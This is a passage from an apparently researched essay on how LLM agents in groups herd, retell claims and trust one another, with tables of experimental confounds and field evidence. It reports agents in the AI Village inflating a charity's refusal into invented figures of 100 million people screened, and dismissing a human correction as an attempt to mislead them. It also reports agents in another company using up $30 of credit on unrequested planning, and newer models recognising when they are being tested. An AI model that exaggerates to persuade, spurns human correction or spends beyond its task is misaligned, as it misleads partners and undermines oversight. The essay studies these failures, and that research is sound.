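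Many of the results also come from small or old models, including the audit's own reruns, which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. More capable models herded less in Hashemi's experiment, so older results may exaggerate the problem. But newer models are apparently also better at recognising experiments, which makes the models companies are most likely to use the hardest to test.

The table lists these confounds, with a sign of each in the data and a way to control for it.

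| Confound | Sign in the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Asking twice | Answers change without peers | Have the agent reconsider alone |
| Repeated text | A wrong answer persuades without a speaker | Show the same text with no source |
| Scripted peers | The effect changes when peers can reply | Compare live peers with recordings of them |
| Leading prompt | The effect fades when one sentence goes | Use a neutral prompt and an opposite one |
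| Known experiment | An invented version gives another result | Use invented tasks and never name the experiment |
| Peers on one model | Peers make the same mistakes | Mix models and match the variety of first answers |
| Message order | The first speaker has more influence | Rotate the order |
| Answers without reasoning | The effect shrinks when agents reason first | Run both versions |
| Extra computation | A lone agent with equal time does as well | Give both the same budget |
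| Small or old models | The effect changes with capability | Repeat with the models that will do the work |

### Agents outside the experiments

The AI Village is the best-documented group chat of agents with open-ended goals. Kozobarich describes how agents there exaggerated a claim as they retold it. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a website they had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. The charity sent a polite, probably automated refusal, which the agents recorded as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check over 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%.

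In the relay experiments, messages lost details and tentative claims became firmer, but the Heifer claim also gained numbers that nobody had reported. The agents making that claim were trying to win over new partners, so they had a reason to exaggerate, unlike the relay agents. A relay test in which agents have something to sell would therefore be closer to some kinds of work.

Agents in the Village have also trusted each other over better evidence. They once spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist, and when humans told them so, they took the correction as an attempt to mislead them, although their logs were evidence only that they had searched. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had answered a reader's comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog instead of Opus's and said it didn't exist. Opus then misread a web page, concluded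 that it had imagined its reply and published an essay about the error, although the reply did exist. Sonnet's message can't have been the only cause of Opus's mistake, because Opus also misread the page.

Elsewhere, agents seem to influence each other very little. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* (2026) reports on Moltbook, a social network with about 200,000 verified agents. Ming Li, a computer scientist who studied it, found that votes and comments didn't change how the agents behaved. This is compatible with the conformity experiments, which show an agent its peers' answers and ask it to answer again. Moltbook doesn't require agents to reconsider, and people were steering many of them. A workplace channel could resemble either setting, depending on whether its agents have to act on what they read.

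Some problems that agents have in workplaces don't appear in most experiments, because the researcher decides when the discussion ends. Science News describes a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. After he asked about their weekend and logged off, they kept planning a hiking trip until they had used up $30 of credit. When he limited their turns, they often used them for compliments.

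Successful teams of agents provide little evidence about how agents combine conflicting estimates, because they tend to work on tasks that split into independent parts. One such team, built by James Zou of Stanford University, organised the results of 55,984 clinical trials. Zou also told Science News that groups of agents compromise when they should defer to an expert, but he was describing research results, so his remark isn't separate evidence from the workplace.

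In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of a large message exchange between agents outside a simulation.

The next table separates findings with some support from the field from those that rest on simulations alone.

| Finding in simulations | Evidence from the field |
|---|---|
| Agents treat agreement as evidence | Village agents accepted a false denial that the logs contradicted |
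| Retelling removes doubts and sources | Village memory files kept conclusions without their uncertainty, and the Heifer claim grew |
| One agent's error spreads to others | Village agents worked from an invented contact list |
| Agents keep useful private facts to themselves | None |
| Agents give copies too much weight | None that measures the weight |
| Teams compromise with their experts | None |
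| Group labels and credentials change conformity | None |
| More capable models herd less | None |

The first three rows show that these things happen, but not how often, because observers mostly write about striking incidents. "None" in the other rows may only mean that nobody could check. An observer who doesn't know what each agent knew can't tell whether it withheld anything. SlackBench used real messages but tested agents only on reading a finished record.

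A company could measure some of this without a simulation, because it eventually learns how many tickets arrive. It could log each agent's ticket forecast before and after the agent reads the channel, then compare both with the actual number. After 50 weeks, it would typically know each source's standard error to within about 10%, which is enough to estimate how much weight the source should have received. Each week, it could also delay B's post for a randomly chosen half of the agents. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would show how far the post moves them during ordinary work.
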